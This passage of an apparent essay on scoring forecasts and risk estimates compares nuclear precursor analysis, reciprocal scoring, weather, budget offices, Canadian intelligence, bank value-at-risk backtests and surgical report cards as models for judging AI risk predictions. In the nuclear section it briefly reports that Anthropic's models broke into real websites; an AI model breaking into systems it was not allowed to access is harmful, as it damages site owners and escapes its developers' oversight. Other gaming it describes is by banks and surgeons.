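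The analysts begin with the reports that plants file when something breaks or someone finds a fault. They discard the minor ones and enter the rest into a model of how accidents unfold. The model takes the failures that occurred as given and calculates the chance that further failures would have damaged the core. A fault counts as a precursor if it adds at least one in a million to that chance. The analysts can therefore record small probabilities of an accident even in years when none occurred.

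*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes how this worked for one year. The NRC received 165 reports, discarded 141 and analyzed 24. Nine of the 24 were precursors, and an inspection found a tenth. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana forced the reactor to shut down and left some safety equipment running on a diesel generator. The analysts put the chance of core damage at six in a million. Events that start an emergency can have a higher threshold, which at Waterford was 18 in a million, so the analysts rejected the fire as a precursor and published the reason.

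The NRC's approach is a disciplined version of "it almost happened" because it applies thresholds set beforehand to every plant's reports. Tetlock's experts, by contrast, decided that they had nearly been right after seeing the result, and only when it helped them.

The NRC has also used the results to judge itself. One of its goals in NRC (1999) is to have no more than one "significant precursor" a year, meaning an event with at least a one in a thousand chance of core damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* counts 63,005 events and conditions that the program evaluated for 1969 to 2005. Of these, 262 passed a one in a million chance of core damage, and 26 passed one in a thousand, an average of 0.7 a year.

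The number of precursors can fall even when total risk does not. Hunter reports 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period of the program. But two of them, both involving a loss of outside power, account for about 65% of the combined risk, and the program's index of total risk shows no significant trend over the decade.

The program's main weakness is that its probabilities come from the NRC's own model. If the model leaves out a way for a reactor to fail, events of that kind will look harmless, and the program may understate the risk for years. Nuclear engineers at least have a detailed account of how a core overheats, and decades of records on how often pumps and generators fail. Nobody has a comparable account for AI. After Anthropic's models broke into real websites, an analyst could describe what had happened but had no agreed way to estimate how many more failures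 it would have taken to cause a catastrophe. The program also depends on plants reporting their faults, whereas Anthropic found its break-ins because it chose to search old records.

### Asking forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring is the boldest remedy because it scores forecasts without any outcome. In Karger and colleagues' design, organizers recruit people with good forecasting records and split them into two groups. Each person predicts the other group's median answer, and closer predictions earn larger prizes. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post on forecasting, explains that if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to predict.

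The method can also reward forecasters for agreeing on an answer they haven't researched carefully. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could do serious research and all answer 500 million, do a quick search and all answer 100 million, or do nothing and all answer zero. Once they have settled on one of these numbers, none of them gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, and expect that good research would lead them to the same number as her, they have to do it too if they want to win.

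Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with answers. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten things for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They told one group that prizes would go to those closest to the truth, and another that prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters. A third group knew that its prizes would be random. The table gives the median error of each group in standard deviations from the third group's average, so lower is better:

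| How people could win a prize | Central forecasts | Full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Brier condition) | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| At random | −0.34 | −0.32 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters did as well on the central forecasts as people who tried to match reality. They did slightly worse on the full range, which included estimates of unusually low and high values. Both groups clearly beat the people who had no reason to be accurate.

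But the superforecasters in this experiment were competing to predict events that would happen within weeks, so the other forecasters were predicting a panel whose prizes depended on accuracy. On extinction, each group would be guessing what the other would say, and no later result would reward either for accuracy. Karger and colleagues came closer to that situation when they asked two teams of a dozen strong forecasters how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' answers converged, and Karger and colleagues judge that the teams' recommendations hold up in hindsight. But the convergence alone is weak evidence, because the method rewards teams for agreeing.

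Karger and colleagues also discuss why forecasters might not report their honest beliefs. Friends on opposite teams could collude, which organizers can discourage by keeping the teams anonymous. Forecasters might be lazy, or might copy a bias they expect the other team to have. They might also ignore something they know if they think the other team doesn't know it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will usually find such information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

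Adding more people to the other team helps when the information is in an obscure article, but not when it is a company secret. If nobody on that team can see Anthropic's unreleased models, an Anthropic employee would score best by forecasting as an outsider would. The choice of forecasters also matters. If the Forecasting Research Institute had asked its concerned and skeptical groups to predict each other's median estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, well-informed participants would have given the other group's number instead of their own.

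*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes using reciprocal scoring to supplement ordinary accuracy scores, which is more defensible than using it alone. Reciprocal scoring can reward careful thought when forecasters share a sound understanding of the subject, but it can't correct a mistake they all make. In 2022, for example, superforecasters gave AI almost no chance of reaching gold at the mathematics olympiad as soon as it did, three years later. Under reciprocal scoring, anyone who privately thought it likely would have scored better by giving the same low figure.

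## Scoring built into the work: weather, public budgets and Canadian intelligence

A rain gauge shows by the next day which forecasters were right, so they don't need to guess each other's answers. Weather services have scored their own forecasts for decades. So have the offices that forecast public budgets, though they wait much longer for results. In the 2000s, one small division of Canadian intelligence analysts also tried scoring its forecasts.

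### Weather

Some weather forecasters opposed attaching numbers to their confidence. Early in the twentieth century W. E. Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, rated his confidence in each forecast from 1 to 5 and counted how often the forecasts in each grade came true. When he described this in an American journal in 1906, a forecaster at the US Weather Bureau objected that the public wanted short, definite forecasts and that the figures would confuse people. The Bureau did not issue rain probabilities nationwide until 1965, fifteen years after Glenn Brier, who worked there, published a way to score them.

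In those forecasts, a 30% chance of rain means a 30% chance that at least a hundredth of an inch will fall at a given point in the forecast area within a stated period, often 12 hours. Many people misread it as rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day, so Cooke's critic had a point about the public. But grading only requires that the forecast and the rain measurement be based on the same definition.

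A forecaster who makes two rain forecasts a day has more than 700 results after a year. An AI developer that released a model every two months would need over a century to collect as many. By the 1970s, American forecasters had improved with all this practice, and when they gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time. Their forecasts were much better calibrated than the small series Brier had reported in 1950.

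*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* uses weather forecasters to illustrate how frequent feedback can limit overconfidence. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, note that doctors also make predictions, but are unlikely to ask whether they were too confident if the patient recovers. Weather forecasters can't change the weather, so people judge them by the forecast alone. An AI developer is more like the doctor, because it both predicts the danger and tries to prevent it.

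Feedback does not improve forecasts when the forecaster has a reason to ignore it. The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, had the same rain gauge data as the government, but for years, when it forecast a 20% chance of rain, rain fell only about 5% of the time. Viewers resent unexpected rain more than an unexpected dry day, so exaggerating the chance of rain was good for business. Government forecasters face some of the same complaints, but their employer also checks how accurate their probabilities are.

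The National Weather Service, as the Bureau is now called, has also scored its forecasters against a formula. In the early 1970s it began giving them rain probabilities calculated statistically from computer models of the atmosphere. Forecasters could accept these figures or change them, and the service scored both versions. For many years the forecasters' changes improved the forecasts on average, though by less and less as the models got better. This is roughly the test of expert overrides that Grove and Meehl wanted for clinicians.

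The service also publishes results for tornado warnings, including some unflattering ones. Roughly seven in ten warnings have been false alarms, about the same as Sergeant Finley's 72 in 100. But Finley's warnings covered a large district for many hours, while a modern warning usually covers an area smaller than a county or two for less than an hour. Forecasters have become far better at a much harder task since 1884, an improvement that the false alarm rate alone doesn't show.

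Weather forecasts are easier to score because observations are shared and easy to get. Weather services exchange readings because no country can forecast from its own data alone, so outsiders can check a forecast without asking the forecaster for evidence. The World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency, also sets standard scores for comparing national forecasting centers. A forecaster whose colleagues are all scored by the same method avoids the problem faced by Codman, who lost patients partly because he published his surgical failures when nobody else did.

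### Public budgets

Budget forecasters get perhaps one useful result a year, and politicians have strong views about what the forecast should show. Until 2010 the Treasury produced the UK's official forecasts, and its head minister, the chancellor, had the final say. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) then took over. Its founding act of 2011 requires it to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year, so the assessment doesn't depend on forecasters volunteering to reveal their own errors.

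The same act tells the OBR to base its forecasts on current government policy and forbids it to consider alternatives. In effect, each forecast is conditional on ministers leaving policy alone, which they seldom do. The OBR's evaluation reports therefore divide the gap between forecast and actual borrowing into several parts:

- policies that ministers announced after the forecast
- changes in how statisticians classify or measure the public finances
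- errors in the forecast of the economy
- whatever is left, which is mostly error in working out how much tax and spending a given economy would produce

Suppose the OBR forecasts borrowing of £100 billion and the government borrows £130 billion. If later policies added £20 billion and unexpectedly high inflation added £12 billion in interest payments, the remaining error is minus £2 billion. The OBR's October 2023 report covered a similar year. After the March 2022 forecast, ministers announced large subsidies for energy bills, and inflation pushed up the interest on government debt.

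Splitting errors this way could easily become an excuse for them. The main protection is that the OBR publishes an estimate of each policy's cost when ministers announce it, so it can't choose a convenient figure after seeing the result. An AI developer that blamed a failed prediction on a change in its safeguards would rarely have published an estimate of that change's effect beforehand.

The clearest case of an evaluation changing a forecast concerns productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work. From 2010 the OBR kept wrongly expecting British productivity growth to return to something like its rate before the 2008 financial crisis. Regular scoring made the mistake hard to ignore, but the OBR still repeated it for about seven years. In its October 2017 evaluation, the OBR announced that it would lower its assumption significantly, and the next month it cut forecast productivity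 growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year. In November 2025 it cut the forecast by another 0.3 points, to 1% a year.

Even the outcomes used to score forecasts can be revised. In September 2023 the UK's statistics office announced that at the end of 2021 the economy had been 0.6% larger than before the pandemic, not 1.2% smaller as it had previously estimated. Anyone who had graded forecasts of the recovery that summer would have had to regrade them.

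In 2024, after a new government complained about the state of the public finances, the OBR reviewed its March forecast for departments' day-to-day spending. It found that the Treasury had known of £9.5 billion in net pressures on that year's budgets and had not told the OBR. The Treasury accepted all ten of the review's recommendations, which gave the OBR more information and a larger role in checking departments' spending plans. That is a better result than most outside reviewers get, and the OBR could cite a legal right to information.

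#### The American version

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) evaluates its forecasts, although the 1974 law that created it imposes no equivalent duty. It publishes a record of its economic forecasts going back to 1976, alongside those of presidents' administrations and an average of private forecasters. Its accuracy has been about the same as theirs, and all of them have made some of their largest errors around recessions. The comparison is a simple form of risk adjustment, because it shows whether other forecasters also did badly in the years when the CBO did.

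Like the OBR, the CBO tries to remove the effects of later laws before it judges its budget projections. It has much more trouble checking its best-known work, estimates of what individual bills would cost. After Congress passes a bill, its effects are usually hard to separate from the rest of a larger program, because nobody can observe what that program would have cost without the bill. Scoring the overall projections therefore leaves many of the office's most influential estimates unchecked.

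Congress can still use those projections to decide how far to trust the CBO. It has some reason to care, since it created the office as an alternative to the president's figures. Both budget offices were created partly because politicians distrusted someone else's forecasts, so a published record is useful to the forecasters too.

### Canadian intelligence

Alan Barnes had neither a measuring instrument like a rain gauge nor a law to help him check the accuracy of intelligence forecasts. From 1995 until he retired in 2011, according to Carleton University's *Alan Barnes*, he directed the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments for the Canadian cabinet's support office and other senior officials. He followed the example of Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis. In 1951 Kent asked colleagues what odds they had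 meant by a "serious possibility" of a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia, and their answers ranged from 1-to-4 to 4-to-1. Kent proposed a fixed list of terms, each with a numerical meaning, but the CIA did not adopt it.

Barnes made a similar list for his own division. "Very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. Analysts wrote the numbers in the internal versions of their reports, and the division removed them before sending the reports out. David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, wrote in Policy Options that the numbers reminded analysts what their words were supposed to mean. The numbers also made it possible to score the forecasts.

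*Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) lists the reasons Barnes later gave for some analysts' reluctance to use numbers. They thought probabilities were hard to calculate for such events and worried that a number would look more precise than it was. They also feared that someone would use the numbers to evaluate them, which did happen, although the published results do not name anyone.

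#### How they scored the forecasts

Barnes was already keeping track of what happened after his division's forecasts when he met Mandel, who offered to do the statistics. They went through reports from March 2005 to December 2011 and recorded every judgment. Many were explanations of past events or forecasts of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely", and the researchers set these aside. The rest shrank further:

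| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| All judgments | 3,881 |
| Forecasts without an "if" | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a number attached | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear yes-or-no outcome | 1,562 |
| After removing team forecasts and incomplete records | 1,514 |

About a third of the plain forecasts were too vague to score, even in a division whose director wanted to score them. Some used words such as "could" or "might", for which the division had no numerical probability. In others, the analyst had not defined the event sharply enough, and the outcome was mixed.

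Two experts from outside the division judged whether the forecasts had come true. Each took a different set, but both judged the same 50 as a check. They agreed on 90% of those, which is good, but a forecast's result still sometimes depended on who graded it. Barnes helped decide which forecasts counted as hard or important, so he was judging his own division, though this could not change whether a forecast had come true.

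#### The results

The analysts did very well. Mandel and Barnes found that 94% of the forecasts pointed in the right direction, with a probability above 50% for events that happened or below 50% for events that didn't. The average Brier score was 0.074, whereas always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.240. That second score means that about 40% or 60% of the events happened. Unlike Finley's tornadoes, the events were not rare, and an analyst who gave the same answer every time would have been right at most about 60% of the time.

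Given one event that happened and one that did not, the analysts would have rated the first as more probable about 94 times in 100. Senior analysts were a little better at this than junior ones, whereas experience made little difference in the studies of clinicians.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered unlikely happened even less often than they had forecast, and events they considered likely happened more often. They were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes think this came from having to defend each forecast to managers and skeptical officials. The analysts still took a position on most questions, with few forecasts between 40% and 60%.

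Mandel and Barnes also worked out a correction. Someone could change each 75% to 90%, each 60% to 75% and each 90% to 100%, with matching changes at the low end. This cut the average distance from perfect calibration from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. (In Policy Options, Mandel had explained the good calibration by saying that about 75% of events given a 75% chance occurred. The correction suggests that the true figure was higher.)

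Mandel and Barnes tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to design it, so it would probably do less well on new ones. The correction would also turn "very unlikely" into "impossible". That might improve the average score, but an official who read that a war was impossible could reasonably stop preparing for it. They warn other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

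The good score did not depend on leaving out the vague forecasts. The Brier score rose to 0.090 when the researchers counted mixed outcomes as partly true, and to 0.097 when they instead included forecasts with words such as "might" and treated each as 50%.

#### Were the questions easy?

In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) praised the study but doubted that it showed unusual skill. The forecasts covered less than six months in 59% of cases and less than a year in 96%, while many of the political forecasts in Tetlock's earlier research covered five years or more. Over half of the Canadian forecasts had Brier scores of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that the answers were often fairly obvious. Weather forecasters can likewise get a better score in Phoenix, where it hardly ever rains, than in St. Louis.

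The near-even split between events that happened and those that didn't is not a very good answer to this, because it can result from how the forecasts are worded. One of the division's forecasts was that distrust between a country and a group was "almost certain" to stop them from forming a stronger alliance. If they formed no stronger alliance, the grader would record that the event had occurred. An analyst could predict that nothing would change in a hundred places, write half the forecasts as "X will continue" and half as "X will not happen", and get an even split.

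Experts rated the forecasts for difficulty and called 55% of them harder. But they rated them after the outcomes were known, and it is difficult to ignore a known outcome. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of a question about a deadly clash between China and Japan in the East China Sea. If no clash occurs by the deadline, a grader may call the question easy, even though one nervous junior officer could have started one.

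*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), also by Mandel and Barnes, examined 3,622 forecasts. Analysts had worded 2,013 of them clearly enough to translate into probabilities, and these again showed good calibration and discrimination, with underconfidence. The forecasts closest to 0% or 100% were slightly worse than the rest at separating what happened from what didn't, whereas they should have been the best if easy questions explained the good results. The reports' key judgments, placed at the front for busy readers, were as good as the other forecasts.

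That is decent evidence that the analysts had some skill, but no other group was given the same questions, so we can't tell how well a well-read outsider would have done. Tetlock and Mellers report that the best teams in their own forecasting competition reached similar Brier scores over similar periods, though on different questions. The other 1,609 forecasts, 44% of the total, were impossible to score, mostly because of imprecise language that presumably made them hard for their readers to interpret too.

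Mandel and Irwin (2021) found in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that Canadian forecasts became substantially less accurate if readers supplied their own meanings for words like "likely". This may help explain why the American reports that Stastny and Lehner scored did so badly, since their readers had to guess what the words meant. Barnes's practice of removing the numbers protected analysts from public embarrassment, but it also gave officials a less accurate forecast than the one in the files.

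#### After Barnes

The forecasts in the first study end in December 2011, the year Barnes retired. Research on Canadian forecasts continued for another decade, but Mandel and other researchers led it, and nothing public indicates that the division kept scoring itself. The analysts do not seem to have received regular scores even while Barnes was in charge, because Mandel and Barnes suggest that they would have learned to be less timid if they had received systematic feedback.

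The results did not visibly harm the division. Mandel, Barnes and Richards (2013) published an early version covering 1,422 forecasts, after a preliminary summary had gone to an American scientific committee on improving intelligence analysis. Barnes received his profession's first award for distinguished career achievement in 2012, but he had also led the office's response to several wars, so the award is weak evidence about the effects of scoring. Nobody appears to have shown that officials trusted the division's reports more afterwards, or that it gained money or staff. In 2021, Mandel and Irwin found that most intelligence organizations still did not track their accuracy.

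In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) complain that intelligence agencies wait for an unusual person to improve their methods. They were writing mainly about Americans such as Kent, but the complaint also applies to Barnes. A successor could drop his system without breaking a rule, and officials who had never seen the numbers would not have missed them.

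### Why some scoring lasted

The three bodies differ on most of the things that might keep scoring going:

| | US National Weather Service | UK Office for Budget Responsibility | Barnes's division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Usually a day or two | One to five years, with later revisions | Usually under a year, but no regular scores for analysts |
| Legal duty | General duty to report on performance | Yearly assessment of past forecasts | None known |
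| Who scores | The service, using instrument readings | The OBR, using official statistics | Two outside experts, with Mandel doing the statistics |
| Dependence on one champion | Low | Low | High |

The Canadian division had the most independent graders, but its scoring is the only one of the three that may have ended when one person retired. The other two bodies largely grade themselves, though this is less of a concern because they don't control the evidence. The OBR's non-executive members must also arrange an outside review of its work at least every five years.

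Fast feedback probably explains why weather services needed so little legal pressure. Forecasters could see the benefit of scoring within a season and use the results in their next forecasts. At the OBR, a forecaster may have changed jobs before the outcome is known, and a minister might prefer that nobody look back, so a legal duty matters more. But the law can only make the OBR publish an assessment, and its long-running error on productivity shows that people may be slow to act on one.

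All three bodies also had many forecasts to score, and forecasting was a large part of their work. A weather service that hides its scores still has to issue a forecast the next morning, and people will notice if it is wrong. Barnes had over a thousand forecasts, but his readers had no easy way to tell how good they were and do not appear to have asked.

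## Scoring imposed from outside: bank risk models and heart surgery

Bank regulators, unlike Barnes's readers, routinely check the accuracy of the estimates they receive, because a bank that underestimates its risks can fail and leave other people to cover its losses. In 1989 New York State began to demand similar evidence from heart surgeons. Both authorities could require this, and under both, some of the people being scored found ways to raise their scores without getting better at their work.

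### How regulators test a bank's risk model

A bank that trades shares, bonds or currencies has to hold capital, money from its owners that can absorb losses. In 1993 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed a fixed formula for the amount. Banks asked to use their own risk models instead, and in 1995 the committee proposed to let them if they accepted regular scoring of those models. The banks were getting something they wanted in return for being scored, which Codman never offered the surgeons of Boston.

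These models estimate *value at risk*. If a bank puts its one-day value at risk at $50 million, it expects to lose more than that on only 1% of trading days. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) explains how to check such estimates. Each day the bank compares its profit or loss with the model's figure, and a loss larger than the value at risk counts as a breach. Every quarter the bank counts its breaches over the last 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model should average 2.5 breaches.

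Under the 1996 rules, a bank's capital requirement was roughly its value at risk over ten days multiplied by at least three. The multiplier rose with the number of breaches, as it still does under the current rules:

| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow (now called amber) | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
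| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

In 1996, a bank with a ten-day value at risk of $100 million therefore needed about $300 million in capital in the green zone and $400 million in the red zone. The Committee meant the increases to make up for the model's error. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of days. If profits and losses follow a normal distribution, a 99% figure is about 14% larger than a 98% one, so correcting the error means raising the multiplier of three by about 0.4.

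The test uses one-day figures because a bank's holdings can change a lot in ten days, which would make the result a poor check on the model's assessment of the original holdings. Even within a day, new trades and fees distort the comparison. The Committee urged banks to test the model against both their actual results and hypothetical ones, the profit or loss they would have made had they kept the previous evening's holdings. The UK's budget forecasters do something similar when they separate their own errors from the effects of new policies.

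#### Bad luck and bad models

Even a perfect model will sometimes have a bad year. If each day has an independent 1% chance of a breach, the chance of exactly $k$ breaches is

$$P(k) = \binom{250}{k}(0.01)^k(0.99)^{250-k}$$

This gives 8.1% for no breaches, 20.5% for one, 25.7% for two, 21.5% for three and 13.4% for four. Together these come to 89.2%, so an accurate model has five or more breaches 10.8% of the time, or about one year in nine. The same calculation for worse models shows how many of them escape notice:

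| Share of days the model really covers | Average breaches a year | Chance of green | Chance of yellow | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

No single cutoff can avoid both flagging accurate models and passing inaccurate ones. A model that has twice as many breaches as it should still passes as green 43.9% of the time. Starting the yellow zone at seven breaches instead of five would wrongly flag an accurate model only 1.4% of the time, but it would let 76.4% of these inaccurate models through.

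The Committee responded by creating a middle zone, the yellow zone, and putting the burden of proof on the bank. The higher multiplier normally applies there unless the bank can persuade the regulator that its model is sound. In the red zone, regulators should raise the multiplier automatically, with a rare exception for a sudden, major shift in the markets. Banks should also explain every breach, separating bad luck from faults such as misreported holdings at a foreign office.

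### Too much caution, and too little

The easiest way to avoid breaches is to exaggerate the risk. In *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (2008), Pérignon, Deng and Wang examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks. Accurate models would have produced about 74 breaches, but the banks had two. Pérignon and colleagues attributed the gap to extreme caution and to models that underestimated how much gains in one business offset losses in another.

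Banks have a reason not to exaggerate their value at risk, because a higher figure means they must hold more capital. But the backtest checks only for too many breaches, so a bank with none gets no warning that its model is badly calibrated. A Brier score would have penalized too much caution as well as too little.

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002) also found cautious estimates at most of the six large American banks they studied in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* The breaches clustered, especially during the market turmoil of 1998. A simple statistical formula fitted to each bank's past profits and losses did at least as well as the bank's elaborate model. This resembles the results for clinicians, except that here one formula was compared with another.

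Clustered breaches are a problem for the test because its error rates assume that a breach on one day doesn't make another more likely. Clustering also means a good record in calm years can be misleading. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2014) found that large banks' estimates were very conservative before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 but had far too many breaches during it. Years of green results before the crisis would therefore have given regulators false reassurance.

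A bank short of capital is tempted to do the opposite and report too little risk. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that when a bank's capital fell, it had substantially more breaches in the next quarter. The effect was strongest when the financial system was under stress.

The penalties partly explain why a bank might understate its risk. If a bank lowers its reported value at risk so that it covers losses on only 97% of days instead of 99%, the reported figure and the capital requirement both fall by about 19%, assuming normally distributed results. If the bank then has seven breaches, the 1996 multiplier rises from 3 to 3.65, which cancels nearly all of the saving, but by then the bank has held less capital for months. A bank that covered only 95% of days would still need about 6% less capital than an honest one even in the red zone,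 because the multiplier stops at 4. Regulators can also forbid a bank to use its model at all, which is a stronger deterrent.

By January 2012, traders in JPMorgan Chase's London office had built up huge positions and exceeded their value-at-risk limit. That month the bank adopted a new model that cut the office's figure from $132 million to $66 million. Part of the reduction was an error. One of the model's spreadsheets divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look calmer than they were. The error was easier to accept because it produced a figure that people wanted. The bank returned to the old model in May and lost about $6 billion on the trades.

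#### What the current rules changed

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* closes several of these gaps. A bank must now test its model against both actual and hypothetical losses, and the higher number of breaches counts. If the bank can't produce a figure for a day, that day counts as a breach, so the bank doesn't gain by losing data. Each trading desk is also tested separately, and a desk with more than 12 breaches in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, has to use the standard formula instead of the model.

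Another test can expose a model that leaves out an important risk before that risk has caused any damage. Every day, the bank compares the profit or loss calculated by its risk model with the figure from its usual pricing systems for the same holdings. A desk loses the right to use the model if the correlation between the two sets of results is below 0.7.

Regulators have also changed the measure banks use to calculate capital, from value at risk to expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst days. Value at risk is an amount that losses should exceed only with a given frequency. It doesn't reflect how far they exceed it, so a loss $1 over the limit and a loss $1 billion over it each count as one breach. But the 250-day backtest still uses value at risk, because counting breaches is much easier than checking an average over a few extreme days.

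### New York publishes its surgeons' results

New York's health department had less to offer the people it wanted to score. In 1988 the state's health commissioner saw figures showing that some hospitals consistently had far more deaths and complications after heart surgery than others. It was unclear whether these hospitals were worse or had sicker patients, as Hannan and colleagues recount in a history of the program. To find out, the state started a register of heart operations in 1989. The main operation was bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around a blocked artery. In December 1990 the department published each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery.

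Newsday, a New York newspaper, sued for the surgeons' individual results. Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996), in *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics*, explain that the department resisted because many surgeons did too few operations for their rates to mean much. The department lost, and Newsday published the figures in December 1991. The state's committee of heart specialists then voted overwhelmingly to advise hospitals to send in data that could not be used to identify surgeons.

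That would have ended surgeon-level scoring, even inside the department. In 1992 the two sides agreed to publish three years of results at a time and to name only surgeons who had done at least 200 operations in one hospital during those years. The department believed this would make the rates stable, but a surgeon with a true death rate of 3%, who should expect 6 deaths in 200 operations, could by chance have anywhere from 2 to 11, a rate of 1% to 5.5%.

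British heart surgeons had a similar experience. According to *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*, in 2003 their professional society reported only whether each surgeon met its standard. Surgeons met it if they fell within a range around the national average so wide that chance alone would put an average surgeon outside it about once in 10,000 times. The Guardian later used freedom of information law to get surgeons' death rates from hospitals and published them, some with no adjustment for how sick the patients were.

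#### Adjusting for sicker patients

*Risk adjustment* tries to make such comparisons fair. Statisticians use past cases to estimate each patient's chance of dying from facts such as age and other illnesses. Adding up these chances gives the number of deaths to expect at a hospital if its care were average. They divide the actual deaths by the expected ones and multiply by the statewide death rate. Suppose the statewide rate is 3% and two hospitals each operate on 1,000 people:

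| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, each with a 1% risk | 900 | 500 |
| High-risk patients, each with a 10% risk | 100 | 500 |
| Expected deaths | 19 | 55 |
| Actual deaths | 25 | 45 |
| Actual death rate | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Actual deaths divided by expected | 1.32 | 0.82 |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 3.9% | 2.5% |

Codman had no method like this adjustment. Without it, Hospital A looks much safer than Hospital B, even though A lost six more patients than expected and B lost ten fewer.

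The adjustment can include only what the register records. Suppose Hospital A's surgeons can tell by examining their 100 high-risk patients that half have a 5% risk of dying and the other half 15%. The formula gives all 100 a risk of 10%. If the surgeons operate only on the healthier half, the formula predicts five deaths among them, but on average only 2.5 will die. The hospital's score improves even though its surgeons are no more skilled and all the data they entered is accurate.

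### Did the reports save lives?

Hannan and colleagues (1994) studied all 57,187 patients who had bypass surgery alone in New York between 1989 and 1992. The risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%, and they believed the program had played a significant role. Hannan had worked with the department on the program, so the study was partly a self-assessment.

The actual death rate fell by much less, from 3.52% to 2.78%, or about 21%. The rest of the improvement came from the adjustment, because hospitals were reporting sicker patients. The patients may really have been sicker, but hospitals may also have kept better records or exaggerated. In 1995 Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld pointed out that hospitals had begun to report some risk factors, such as chronic lung disease, much more often. Chassin and colleagues report that when the department audited the data, expected deaths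 calculated from patients' medical records did not differ significantly from those based on what hospitals had submitted. Such an audit can detect a hospital that reports illnesses its medical records don't show, but it can't detect whether doctors have started to note more illnesses in the records themselves.

Results from Massachusetts cast doubt on whether publication caused the fall in New York's death rate. Ghali, Ash and colleagues found in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* that the actual death rate for bypass surgery in Massachusetts fell from 4.7% in 1990 to 3.3% in 1994. The risk-adjusted rate fell by 42%, about as much as New York's, although Massachusetts had no statewide reporting of surgical results. Surgery was improving in many places during these years.

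But a study of Medicare patients, who are mostly 65 or older, found that deaths after bypass surgery fell more in New York (33%) than nationally (19%), according to *Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes*. By 1992 New York had the lowest risk-adjusted rate of any state, according to California Healthline's *Cardiac Care*. Northern New England took a different approach. Surgeons there shared their results in a regional group and studied why patients were dying, and Relias Media's *Cutting bypass variation, collaborative saves lives* reports that the region tied with New York for the lowest death rate in the country. New York's program probably helped somewhat, but these comparisons can't show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

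#### The patients surgeons turned away

All of these figures count only people who had an operation. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) also covered people who might have had one. It used Medicare records for elderly heart attack patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994, and compared the trend in New York and Pennsylvania, which had both introduced surgical report cards, with the trend elsewhere. Surgeons' decisions about whom to operate on don't affect who has a heart attack, so they couldn't change which patients were counted.

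Bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, by about 4% to 5% as measured by how much hospital care they had needed the year before, but heart attack patients did not. Hospitals did more bypass operations, but all of the increase went to healthier people. Among sicker heart attack patients, the share who returned to the hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and more had another heart attack. There was weak evidence that deaths rose among heart attack patients overall.

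When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, as earlier studies had, they also found that the death rate fell by about one percentage point. The report cards could therefore seem to save lives while making sick people worse off. Some patients benefited from being better matched to hospitals. Teaching hospitals, which are often better equipped for difficult cases, treated a growing share of the sickest heart attack patients.

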